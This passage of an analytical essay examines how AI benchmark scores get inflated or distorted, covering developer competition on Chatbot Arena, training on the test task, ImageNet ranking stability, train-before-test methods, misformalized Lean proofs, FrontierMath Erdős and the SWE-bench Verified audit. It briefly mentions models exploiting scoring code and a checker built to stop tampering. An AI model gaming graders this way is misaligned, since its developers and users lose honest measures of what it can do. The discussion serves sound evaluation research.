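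Employers have a related problem with work that nobody measures. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and employees respond strongly to incentives. If a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from another valuable task, a smaller bonus or none may be best. Similarly, a coding benchmark could cause the harm described in Campbell's second law if it led a developer to neglect its model's honesty or reliability to improve the model's coding.

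Their remedy is hard to apply to AI. An employer can lower a bonus, but customers, investors and the press jointly determine what a benchmark score is worth. The people who run a benchmark have more control over $w$ than over $\lambda$.

### How developers respond on Chatbot Arena

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analyzes competition in which developers divide their investment among skills such as coding and mathematics to win as many comparisons with rivals as possible. Developers can end up building similar models if they are equally good at turning investment into each skill, but they may specialize if some have a lasting advantage in one skill.

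Sharp competition can leave developers with no stable level of investment. Suppose a model that leads by $z$ points wins with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\tau z})$, where a larger $\tau$ means that a small lead wins more often, and each point costs $\alpha$. Raman and colleagues show that for two developers, no pair of fixed investments is stable once $\tau$ exceeds $4\alpha$, because one developer could always gain by changing its own. Competition may well be this sharp on benchmarks where first place brings most of the publicity.

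They also examined ratings from Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena, for 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026. In 106 cases, a new model replaced a developer's top-rated one. For every ten additional points by which the developer had trailed its best rival in a category, its rating there improved by 4.8 more points on average. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since an unluckily low old rating exaggerates both the gap and the later improvement. Raman and colleagues split a sample of votes into random halves and found that luck alone would account for about one of the 4.8 points. That sample covered only four months and three of the eight categories, but luck would have to matter far more in the rest of the data to explain the whole pattern.

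The ratings gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model also shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. Yet some developers kept their own strengths and weaknesses, such as Cohere's relative strength in creative writing.

Developers thus seem to improve most where the leaderboard shows they are weak. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard causes this, and a developer might have found a weakness some other way before fixing it. Their data also can't separate $a$ from $b$, because both the gap and the improvement are measured by Arena votes. A developer that became better at coding would look the same as one that became better at pleasing Arena's coding voters.

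Usage data are only weak evidence that Arena ratings reflect what users want. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled about 70% of the text, but users may have picked those models because of their ratings.

Some responses to leaderboards involve no training. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that entering ten copies of a carefully chosen model typically moved another model up by one to seven places, and in one case from 19th to 4th. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that developers may also enter weak models that could never lead the main ranking but might top a narrower one, such as a list of open-weight models. The two-effort model does not account for either tactic, because a rank can change without anyone spending effort on $a$ or $b$.

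### Predicting the response to a new test

These models all assume that developers respond in known and stable ways. Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge that their evaluator has to know how effort turns into marks. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes a different assumption by letting the people being assessed have incomplete knowledge of the rule and of how their features affect one another. AI developers often have incomplete knowledge too, since they can't be sure how a change in training will affect a score. A newly discovered exploit can also raise $w$ suddenly. Past scores would have been little help in predicting the exploits that the Berkeley program used.

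This objection means we shouldn't expect a formula with two kinds of effort to predict precisely how much a benchmark's scores will be inflated next year. It matters less for the conclusion that rankings are safer when shortcuts are equally effective for everyone, because that conclusion doesn't depend on knowing the exact costs. The claim that higher rewards leave the benchmark-specific share unchanged is much more fragile. If shortcuts require a fixed outlay $F$, for example to build a collection of practice tasks, a developer will use them only when $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 w^2$ exceeds $F$. A benchmark might then be trustworthy at low stakes but suddenly become unreliable as the stakes rise.

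As a partial answer to the problem of prediction, Lucas argued that people's responses to a policy become predictable when the policy follows a rule they understand. In his example, an investment tax credit that firms expect to be brief can have several times the immediate effect of one they expect to last. Benchmark designers who want predictable responses would therefore announce how they score models and how long they will use a test, which they could do without revealing the test items. A developer that expects a benchmark to matter for five years has more reason to pay for special practice tasks than one that expects it to be gone in a month.

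Benchmark designers also respond to developers, for instance by repairing a test after someone exploits it. Economists raised the same difficulty against Lucas. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that Lucas's critique also applies to his own method of evaluating policy. Grossman proposes modelling the policymakers' choices as well. For a benchmark, that would mean forecasting how designers and developers would respond to each other.

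It is hard to name an AI quantity that stays the same however people target it. The value of $w$ may not change if customers simply pay more per point, but it will if developers spend the extra money finding better shortcuts. Even a program's speed, a physical measurement, was specific to the test settings in some of Gallego's experiments. Instead of looking for such a quantity, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues try to equalize benchmark-specific effort by giving every model the same practice before testing it.

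A more modest aim is to estimate how developers respond to one kind of test under one set of rules. This requires repeated observations of the same developers under different rewards, and a measure of capability that they weren't optimizing for. Regulators have had decades to observe how carmakers respond to emissions tests, but models may saturate an AI benchmark before anyone has collected enough data.

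## Why rankings survived on ImageNet and shifted for language models

Image recognition is one field where researchers competed on the same benchmarks for long enough to study the results. The main benchmark was ImageNet, which tests whether a model can sort photographs into a thousand categories. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, and for most of the following decade researchers tuned their methods to the same public images. If targeting a score makes it a poor measure, the effect should be easy to find here.

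The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks did limited damage, though he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the case against benchmarks, including the warning in Goodhart's law. Statisticians recommended keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers published it online. The field still made progress, and Hardt thinks nobody has properly explained why.

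He separates a model's score from its rank. Accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models often does. Rankings are therefore "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

Hardt's argument supports only the ranking of models, which is less than most people claim for a benchmark. A ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two network designs. But a hospital needs to know whether a model misreads one scan in ten or one in a hundred, and the argument gives it no reason to trust a published accuracy figure.

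### New test data for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. They followed the original creators' procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, the drop Koyejo cites, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

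The order of the models hardly changed. A model that scored one point higher than another on the old ImageNet images scored about 1.1 points higher on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10 the gap grew to about 1.7 points. Researchers had developed the best models after years of feedback from the old images. If that feedback had mainly led them to fit their models to those images, the best models should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones, but they tended to lose the least. Recht and colleagues think the scores fell because the new images were slightly harder.

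Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, allows a cleaner test of the effects of reusing test data. Entrants can repeatedly check their scores on one part of the hidden data, which produces a public ranking. The organizers use another part only once, for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Both parts usually come from the same source, so differences in difficulty are less of a concern than with the new ImageNet photographs. But contests last only months, so they can't show the effects of ten years of reuse.

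Salaudeen and Hardt ran a harder test with ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet only in its size and number of classes. They selected its images from a noisy web crawl using only the caption text, whereas ImageNet was carefully curated. They then trained the best-known ImageNet designs on it from scratch. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the ranking of the designs replicated perfectly, and so did each design's relative improvement over earlier ones.

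Simple arithmetic explains how a ranking can survive bad labels that spoil the scores. Suppose a test has two possible answers, and the answer key is wrong on a random fraction $e$ of the items. A model with true accuracy $a$ then gets a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a.$$

If 10% of the answer key is wrong, models that are truly 90% and 80% accurate score 82% and 74%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still leads as long as less than half of the key is wrong. This assumes that errors in the key are unrelated to the models' mistakes.

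ImageNot tests model designs. Researchers retrain each design on the new dataset, so it cannot carry over memorized photographs from the old one. The experiment is strong evidence that ImageNet identified better ways of building image classifiers. It provides less evidence about rankings of finished models whose makers trained them on different data.

### Why a decade of reuse did so little harm

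Hardt's essay counts more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results, many of which required several evaluations, and CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images. The theory of reused test sets gives almost no guarantee for that many evaluations on so few images. But it describes the worst case, in which someone uses every score as a clue to the answers. Most researchers were trying out ideas they expected to work on photographs in general.

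The models also tended to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that ImageNet models agreed with each other far more than their accuracy alone would predict. Suppose two models each get 90% of 10,000 images right. If their mistakes were unrelated, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.42 percentage points. If exactly one model is right on only 4% of the images, the standard error falls to 0.2 points. A test set that happens to be easy raises both scores, so most of the luck cancels out when we compare them.

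Rankings probably also survived on ImageNet because competitors were equally prepared. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) points out that older benchmarks came with a fixed training set, which every competitor had to use. A higher score therefore usually meant a better method of learning from the same examples.

### Language models arrive with different preparation

Most benchmarks for language models supply only the test. Each developer chooses its own training data and often keeps them secret. Hardt compares this to an exam for which some students have crammed, and asks whether we would prefer a worse student who prepared well or a better one who didn't. (He also argues that combining many tests into one ranking makes the order less stable.)

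Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stress that training on the test task differs from contamination, because it doesn't require any test items. A model trained on 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources has trained on MMLU's task, even if its training data contains no MMLU questions.

Developers do this in several ways. The makers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo added examples of instructions and responses to their training text. The makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the mixture of training text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

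*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more systematic method. It converts benchmark examples and a sample of web documents into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and scores each document by its closeness to the examples. A second program learns to predict these scores and then scores billions of documents. Developers can use the scores to rank and filter the documents, choosing training text that resembles the benchmark without needing to copy any test questions.

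### 56 models before and after equal practice

To measure the effect on scores, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, meaning models not yet tuned to follow instructions, on MMLU and GSM8K. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared the models trained before November 2023 with those trained later. They chose that date because developers' reports began to mention training on the test task around then, and moving it by a few months made little difference.

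Newer models often have more computing power behind them, so the comparison had to allow for that. The researchers fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon,$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $C$ is the computation used in training, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training text. Below the threshold $c_e$, models do no better than the guessing rate $r$. Above it, accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation, at a rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The lead of the newer models at equal computation is therefore $\theta$, which came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

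The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions, going through them three times. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal, some from the level of guessing, while newer ones gained little. The newer models' lead became small and statistically insignificant on both tests.

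The researchers used MMLU to check whether the practice settings suited older models better. They picked the best of several learning rates for each newer model and left the older models' settings unchanged. The estimated difference moved only from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones.

They also tried to reproduce the original gap using only older models. They gave copies of those models one round of practice and compared them with the unpractised originals. The copies led the originals by slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones. After both groups received further practice, the lead vanished again, so the procedure can remove an advantage the researchers created themselves.

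The best evidence against contamination as the main cause comes from changing the question format. In multiple choice, the prompt lists four answers and the model picks one. In a "cloze" test, the prompt contains only the question, and the researcher checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. ARC Challenge, which tests school science, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense, normally use the cloze format.

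| Test and format | Newer models' lead at equal computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | About 7 points |
| MMLU, cloze | Small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag, cloze | Small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag, multiple choice | Roughly as large as on MMLU |
| ARC and HellaSwag, multiple choice, after equal practice | No large or significant lead |

A model that had memorized MMLU's answers should have kept some advantage in the cloze format. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing much more than the older ones. GSM8K had no matching change of format, so contamination is harder to rule out there. The results after equal practice still count against contamination, because a model that had memorized GSM8K's answers should have kept its lead.

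Equal practice also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places and a maximum of 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 and the maximum 16. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and Pythia, an older family, did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three followed nearly the same relation between computation and accuracy. Unequal preparation had inflated some language models' scores much more than others, whereas the photographs had made every ImageNet model look worse.

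Unfamiliar tasks also partly explain some apparently sudden jumps in ability. Older models start to beat guessing on MMLU when their training uses around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. After 64,000 practice questions, they do so at about $6 \times 10^{20}$, roughly a seventeenth as many. Training computation then explains 95% of the variation in their scores, up from 63%.

### What the vanished lead means

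These results support a stronger conclusion about MMLU than about GSM8K. MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, so skill at choosing among four options is irrelevant. GSM8K is supposed to measure skill at school mathematics, and practising 600,000 mathematics problems is a reasonable way to acquire it. The newer models may really have been 19 points better at such problems. Giving an older model the same practice shows only that it could have caught up, which matters if someone takes the newer models' lead as evidence of better reasoning in general.

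Equal practice might also hide some real differences between models, though models trained with more computation still did better afterwards. If a developer had found a better way to teach models mathematics, training every model on a lot of mathematics could conceal that improvement. The newer models also had practical advantages. Llama 3 8B nearly matched Llama 2 70B with about the same amount of training computation, and a model with far fewer parameters is much cheaper to run.

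To interpret the result causally, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues must assume that practice eventually stops helping and that all the models reached that point. They must also assume that practice after the main training has much the same effect as similar material mixed into that training. The first assumption is plausible because older models did catch up. The researchers found similar results on five harder benchmarks and with 36 chat and instruction models, though the newest models in the study date from 2024.

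The method takes much more computing time than testing alone. The practice took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, while the testing took about 400. Suitable practice material may also be expensive or unavailable. If one developer has excellent private material, an evaluator without it may be unable to cancel that developer's advantage.

### Do benchmarks agree after equal practice?

If unequal preparation distorts rankings, removing it should make different benchmarks agree more often. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They trained every model on each benchmark's own training examples, which made 1,464 trained models, and then ran the tests. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

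$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of models in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Average agreement between benchmarks was 0.52 when the researchers tested the models as released and 0.76 after equal practice. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore disagreed on which model was better for 24% of model pairs at first and 12% afterwards. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics tests agreed only moderately at first, at 0.55, but their agreement rose to 0.84. Average agreement between Natural Questions Open, a test of factual questions, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

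Practice could have imposed this order by teaching all the models to behave alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models before any practice by how well they predicted text from 2025, which was too recent for any of them to have seen. Among base models, this ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings after practice at 0.78, which suggests that practice brought out an order that already existed. The figure was only 0.51 for models tuned to follow instructions, because that tuning tends to make them worse at predicting ordinary text.

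After practice, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models trained with more computation tended to score higher on that factor. As in Desai and colleagues' comparison, some of the high agreement therefore probably reflects the wide range of model sizes, here from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The range was the same before practice, so it can't explain the increase in agreement, but agreement would probably be lower among a few leading models of similar ability. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies in training, such as many models failing to improve, so the average describes benchmarks on which practice works.

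Some of the remaining disagreement is noise. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes giving each model a range of possible ranks and putting models in the same tier when the data don't show which is better. Halving the expected inflation of the winner's score takes about four times as many test tasks, so confirming a small lead requires many tasks even when every model has had the same preparation.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. An evaluator who gives every model the same practice material could therefore still favour some models by choosing material that suits them.

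Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question, then answers the benchmark's other questions many times, and training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer. This raised a measure of rank agreement between two mathematics benchmarks from 0.58 to 0.91. Although the model practises on the test questions, it doesn't see their answers, and the results were almost the same when models practised on half of one test and were scored on the other half.

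This procedure nearly eliminated the average lead of 27 points that specially trained mathematics models had over their base model. The size of that reduction is uncertain because the 27 points come from scores in the original papers, whose test settings may have differed. One group of models, trained on answers from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead and seems to have gained something beyond practice with the test's format.

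### Whether developers would stop targeting the test

If every model practises before a test, a developer gets less benefit from practising in advance. Chen and colleagues express this as a game. Developer $i$ has a model of quality $\theta_i$ and adds an amount $e_i$ of training aimed at the benchmark. The designer adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every model, so the final score is

$$v_i = v(\theta_i,\ e_i + \Delta).$$

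Developers are rewarded for rank and pay for their own extra training. Chen and colleagues prove that this competition generally has no stable outcome, as in Raman and colleagues' model of sharp competition, if the designer gives the models no practice. Under certain conditions, enough shared practice produces exactly one stable outcome, in which the models rank by quality and no developer does extra training for the test.

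Diminishing returns make this possible. Suppose model A would score 72 and model B 70 without any practice, and $x$ thousand steps of practice add $10(1 - e^{-x})$ points to either. B can overtake an unpractised A with about 220 steps. If the designer first gives both models 1,000 steps, B needs about 780 more. After 2,000 shared steps, B can gain at most 1.4 more points, which is too few to close the two-point gap.

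In a case study, Chen and colleagues estimated that after 3,000 shared training steps, a developer would need at least 384,668 more to change the ranking. They plot five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which differ far more than rival flagship models usually do. A developer only slightly behind would need much less extra training. They also assume that the developer's training and the designer's are interchangeable, but a model that has memorized the answers or learned to exploit the scoring could keep its advantage after the other models receive the shared training.

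### What a model could become and what users get

Most people use a model without training it further. A chatbot trained on thousands of tax questions gives better tax answers than one that wasn't, and a customer with a tax question has little reason to care that the other model could have learned to do the same. Giving both models the same training before comparing them removes a difference that matters to that customer.

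Wang and Heckel's medical results show how large such a difference can be. They asked models to diagnose patients from their histories, examination findings and test results. Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, was right in 21.9% of cases as released and in 42.3% after further training. A clinic that installed the released model without training it further would get the lower accuracy.

In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that the two kinds of test measure different things, and they recommend reporting both. Testing models as released shows which works best immediately, while testing them after equal practice shows which adapts best to new training. The second result is useful to a company that plans to train a model on its own documents, or to a developer comparing half-finished models.

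They also argue that even ordinary users should care about potential, because no benchmark matches a user's work exactly and results on released models transfer poorly between tests. That poor transfer is a good reason to distrust a ranking from a single benchmark, but it doesn't show that the ranking after practice is a better guide for someone who won't train the model. The rise from 0.52 to 0.76 came from comparing practised models on one test with practised models on another. An ordinary user needs to know how well the practised ranking on one test predicts how released models perform on a different task. Until someone measures that, a trial on the user's own work is better evidence than either ranking.

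### Closed models

To give every model the same practice, an evaluator has to change each model's parameters. Researchers could obtain and train the parameters of all the models in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues concede that some commercial providers don't easily allow this, and they blame the providers. That may be fair, but it doesn't help anyone compare the leading closed models of 2026. A company that offers a training service still decides which models customers can train and how much control they get, so an evaluator may be unable to run the same procedure on two companies' models.

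Putting worked examples in the prompt is easier but much less effective. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the gaps of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K even with five examples in every prompt. The cloze format removed the gap on MMLU, but it requires the probabilities a model assigns to different answers, which a provider may not disclose.

Even with full access to the models, many newer benchmarks no longer come with examples to train them on. Wang and Heckel's method doesn't need such examples. It also takes less compute than practice on a separate dataset. In one comparison, it used 6.6 times as much as an ordinary test, while practice used 32 times as much. But the method depends on many attempts reaching the same answer, so it doesn't suit programming, where two correct programs can look quite different. Wang and Heckel also haven't extended it to tasks in which a model works through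 a series of actions. So far, there is no tested way to give a closed model that repairs software or operates a computer the same training as its rivals in order to separate its capability from its preparation.

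## When the task is itself the target

Training toward a test is progress if the tested task is what people want done. A developer that trains a model on thousands of software repairs, for example, may be giving its customers exactly what they want, a model that repairs software. This weakens the case for giving every model the same practice before a test, which makes sense if practice is an unfair advantage. Anyone who makes this reply rejects premise 1 of the argument from competition, which is that a score is meaningful only because scores and capability were once correlated in models that nobody had trained for the test.

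### Tests worth teaching to

American educators argued about the same question in the 1980s, when states were introducing tests that pupils had to pass to graduate and critics complained that teachers were teaching to the test. In *The Merits of Measurement-Driven Instruction*, W. James Popham (1987) argued that if high stakes make teachers teach whatever is on the test, the state should test what deserves teaching. He set conditions for such a test, including defensible content, skills described clearly enough to guide lessons, and few enough targets for a teacher to manage.

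John Frederiksen and Allan Collins (1989), in *A Systems Approach to Educational Testing*, called a test "systemically valid" if it leads schools to change their teaching in ways that develop the skill it is meant to measure. They favoured direct tests, such as judging pupils' writing by having them write, and wanted pupils and teachers to know the scoring criteria. In the model of a developer with two kinds of effort, such a test has a small $w$, because shortcuts raise the score little compared with real improvement.

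In *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, Samuel Messick (1994) distinguished between assessing a performance for its own sake and assessing it as evidence of a skill. Judges at an Olympic figure-skating competition assess the performance itself, but examiners care about an essay mainly as evidence of how well the candidate writes. Task-centred assessment starts from a task worth doing, while construct-centred assessment starts from a skill and looks for tasks that would reveal it. Messick generally preferred to start from the skill, since people who start from a task tend to draw conclusions about a skill anyway.

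Daniel Koretz objects in *Measuring Up* (2008) that most tests are small samples from a much wider domain. If a vocabulary test has 40 words, a teacher can raise every pupil's score to 100% by teaching those words. The words may all be useful, but they add only 0.4% to a vocabulary of 10,000. So it isn't enough for the items to be worth learning. The reply works for the skater because the performance is all that is being measured, but it fails for the vocabulary test because the test leaves out almost all the words it is meant to represent.

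### Four conditions

Most AI benchmarks fall somewhere between these two cases, so we need to know what would make the reply hold. Suppose a user wants a model to do one kind of task. Let $s$ be the share of test cases on which the scorer accepts the model's work, $t$ the share that the model really solves, and $u$ the share it would solve in the user's own work. Let $\ell$ be the value of whatever gets worse along the way, in the same units. The model is then worth $u - \ell$ to the user, and the score overstates this by

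$$s - (u - \ell) = (s - t) + (t - u) + \ell.$$

Each term on the right gives a condition, and the limits of the equation give one more:

- The claim goes no further than the task, because $u$ describes only one kind of work.
- The test cases cover the situations of use, which keeps $t - u$ small. The model must also meet the cases as it would meet real ones, without having seen the answers.
- The scorer accepts only real success, which keeps $s - t$ small.
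- Nobody buys success with a loss that the test doesn't measure, which keeps $\ell$ small.

A test can break these conditions somewhat and still be a good target. If a score is always five points too high, a ten-point rise is still a ten-point improvement. The test becomes a worse target when training increases the terms on the right.

### Chess and faster programs

Chess comes close to the ideal, since the rules fully define a win. IBM built special chips for Deep Blue and hired grandmasters to help prepare it for its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Targeting chess this way did not make the victory less real, but it limited what people could conclude from it, because Deep Blue played superb chess and could do nothing else. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that year that computer chess had developed as genetics might have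 if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race.

Making a fixed program run faster is almost as clean a target, if the scorer also checks the program's output. The test cases matter more here. Gallego's program, with its fast route for the tested settings, would have greatly helped someone who used only those settings, but everyone else would have been better off with the original. Faster code can also have hidden drawbacks, such as using more memory or being impossible to maintain.

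The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest of this sort, to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. In April 2026, METR sorted the contributions into those made by people and those made by AI agents, to see what we can learn from such contests about the pace of AI research. A new record really does shorten that training run. We would need further evidence to show that the same technique speeds up the training of a large model, and more still to show that AI research as a whole is accelerating.

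### Machine-checked proofs

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes an extreme case from November 2026. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checkers had accepted it. People could hardly have checked such a long proof by hand that quickly, but an error could survive only if every checker had a bug that missed it.

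However, a checker establishes only the statement it receives. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a library of open problems written in Lean, uses the word "misformalization" for a formal statement that fails to capture the intended one. Sometimes the person writing the Lean code mistranslates a clear problem, and sometimes the original wording leaves out a detail or isn't what its author meant. *h1* (2026) audited statements from the library and found, for example, that the Lean version of a problem about the smallest triangle formed by a set of points allowed negative areas and let a triangle use the same point twice. A valid proof would therefore have established nothing about the intended question.

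Even rare mistakes of this kind matter when a model attempts many problems, because a faulty statement is often much easier to prove than the intended one. Suppose 10 of 500 formal statements are faulty, and a model can prove all 10 of them and 2% of the other 490. The checker will accept about 20 proofs, and half of them will be proofs of faulty statements. The risk depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures about integer sequences, which involve mostly elementary operations and so leave less room for mistranslation.

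A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI released a paper and Lean code claiming to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two. It finds that one lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. It also finds a place where both a bound and the argument for it differ.

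In a simpler experiment, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The statement is true, but the proof factorized the expression wrongly. When they asked the model to write that argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors instead. A reader who saw only that Lean accepted the code might have believed the faulty argument.

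They don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. The machine check is therefore evidence that the theorem is true, assuming the formal statement is right, but not that the written argument is sound.

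Mathematicians also want proofs they can understand and learn from, which a proof-checker doesn't measure. First Proof (2026) had thirty experts grade AI solutions to ten research problems. The best system solved nine of them, but a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Citations had improved substantially since earlier models, so these results don't mean that training for correctness made the writing worse. But a developer who trains a model only to pass the checker has little reason to fix the writing.

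### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

Benchmarks of unsolved problems also rule out memorized solutions, because none exist yet. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI released a set of 68 conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were still open. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a solution to each problem had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person produced it.

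A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. The proof-checker requires the original statement unchanged, allows only Lean's standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof where the model can't tamper with it, which blocks most ways of exploiting the scoring code. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures and the other four models solved none. Astra also solved a third, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it cost $405, which was over the limit.

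A model trained purely to do well on this benchmark would have to produce new mathematics that experts want, so it is hard to see what would be wrong with targeting the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Even if OpenAI had deliberately targeted the benchmark's problems, the conjectures would be just as settled.

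The 3% score needs no margin of error as a record of what happened on these conjectures, but people will read it as the chance that Astra could solve another problem of this kind. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample, two successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 10%. But they aren't a random sample, since they reflect Bloom's interests. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums all differ, and one new idea might settle several of them.

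With more attempts, larger budgets and varied settings, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once, two of them in only one attempt out of three. The extra attempts brought the total cost to over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Adamczewski and Bloom rightly keep the two results separate. They also cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI companies announce their successes but not their failures. Although one proof is enough to show that a theorem is true, a success rate can't be calculated without counting the failures.

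Errors in the formal statements are another possible weakness. Fifty of the statements came from the *Formal Conjectures* library, and Epoch AI used software to write the other eighteen, which Bloom then reviewed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that errors may remain and that Epoch AI was seeking further expert review. Requiring proofs in Lean can also make a score too low. An AI proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite.

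Once people publish solutions, future models may learn them from training data. Epoch AI's answer is to drop the conjectures solved before a model's training ended and compare all models on the rest. This comparison is fair, but the remaining conjectures will be harder. If all 17 solved conjectures had to be dropped, Astra's official score on the other 51 would be zero, the same as the four models it beat.

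### How SWE-bench scores a repair

Software repair is a harder case for the reply. Developers train for it heavily, customers plainly want it, and running a program seems an objective way to check it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from problems that people reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the repair, then edits the code. Hidden tests check that the edit fixes the fault and that features that worked before still work. A task counts as solved only if all the tests pass.

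Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unclear or had unfair tests. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and in August 2024 released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Its scores soon became a standard part of new model announcements. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how the scores then spread to sales presentations and purchasing decisions.

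OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that led the company to drop the benchmark. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests explained the slow progress. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each task. They found flaws of several kinds in 59.4% of the tasks.

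In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the model had no way to know. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a working repair with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description had left out. One task described a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three. A further 5.1% had other problems.

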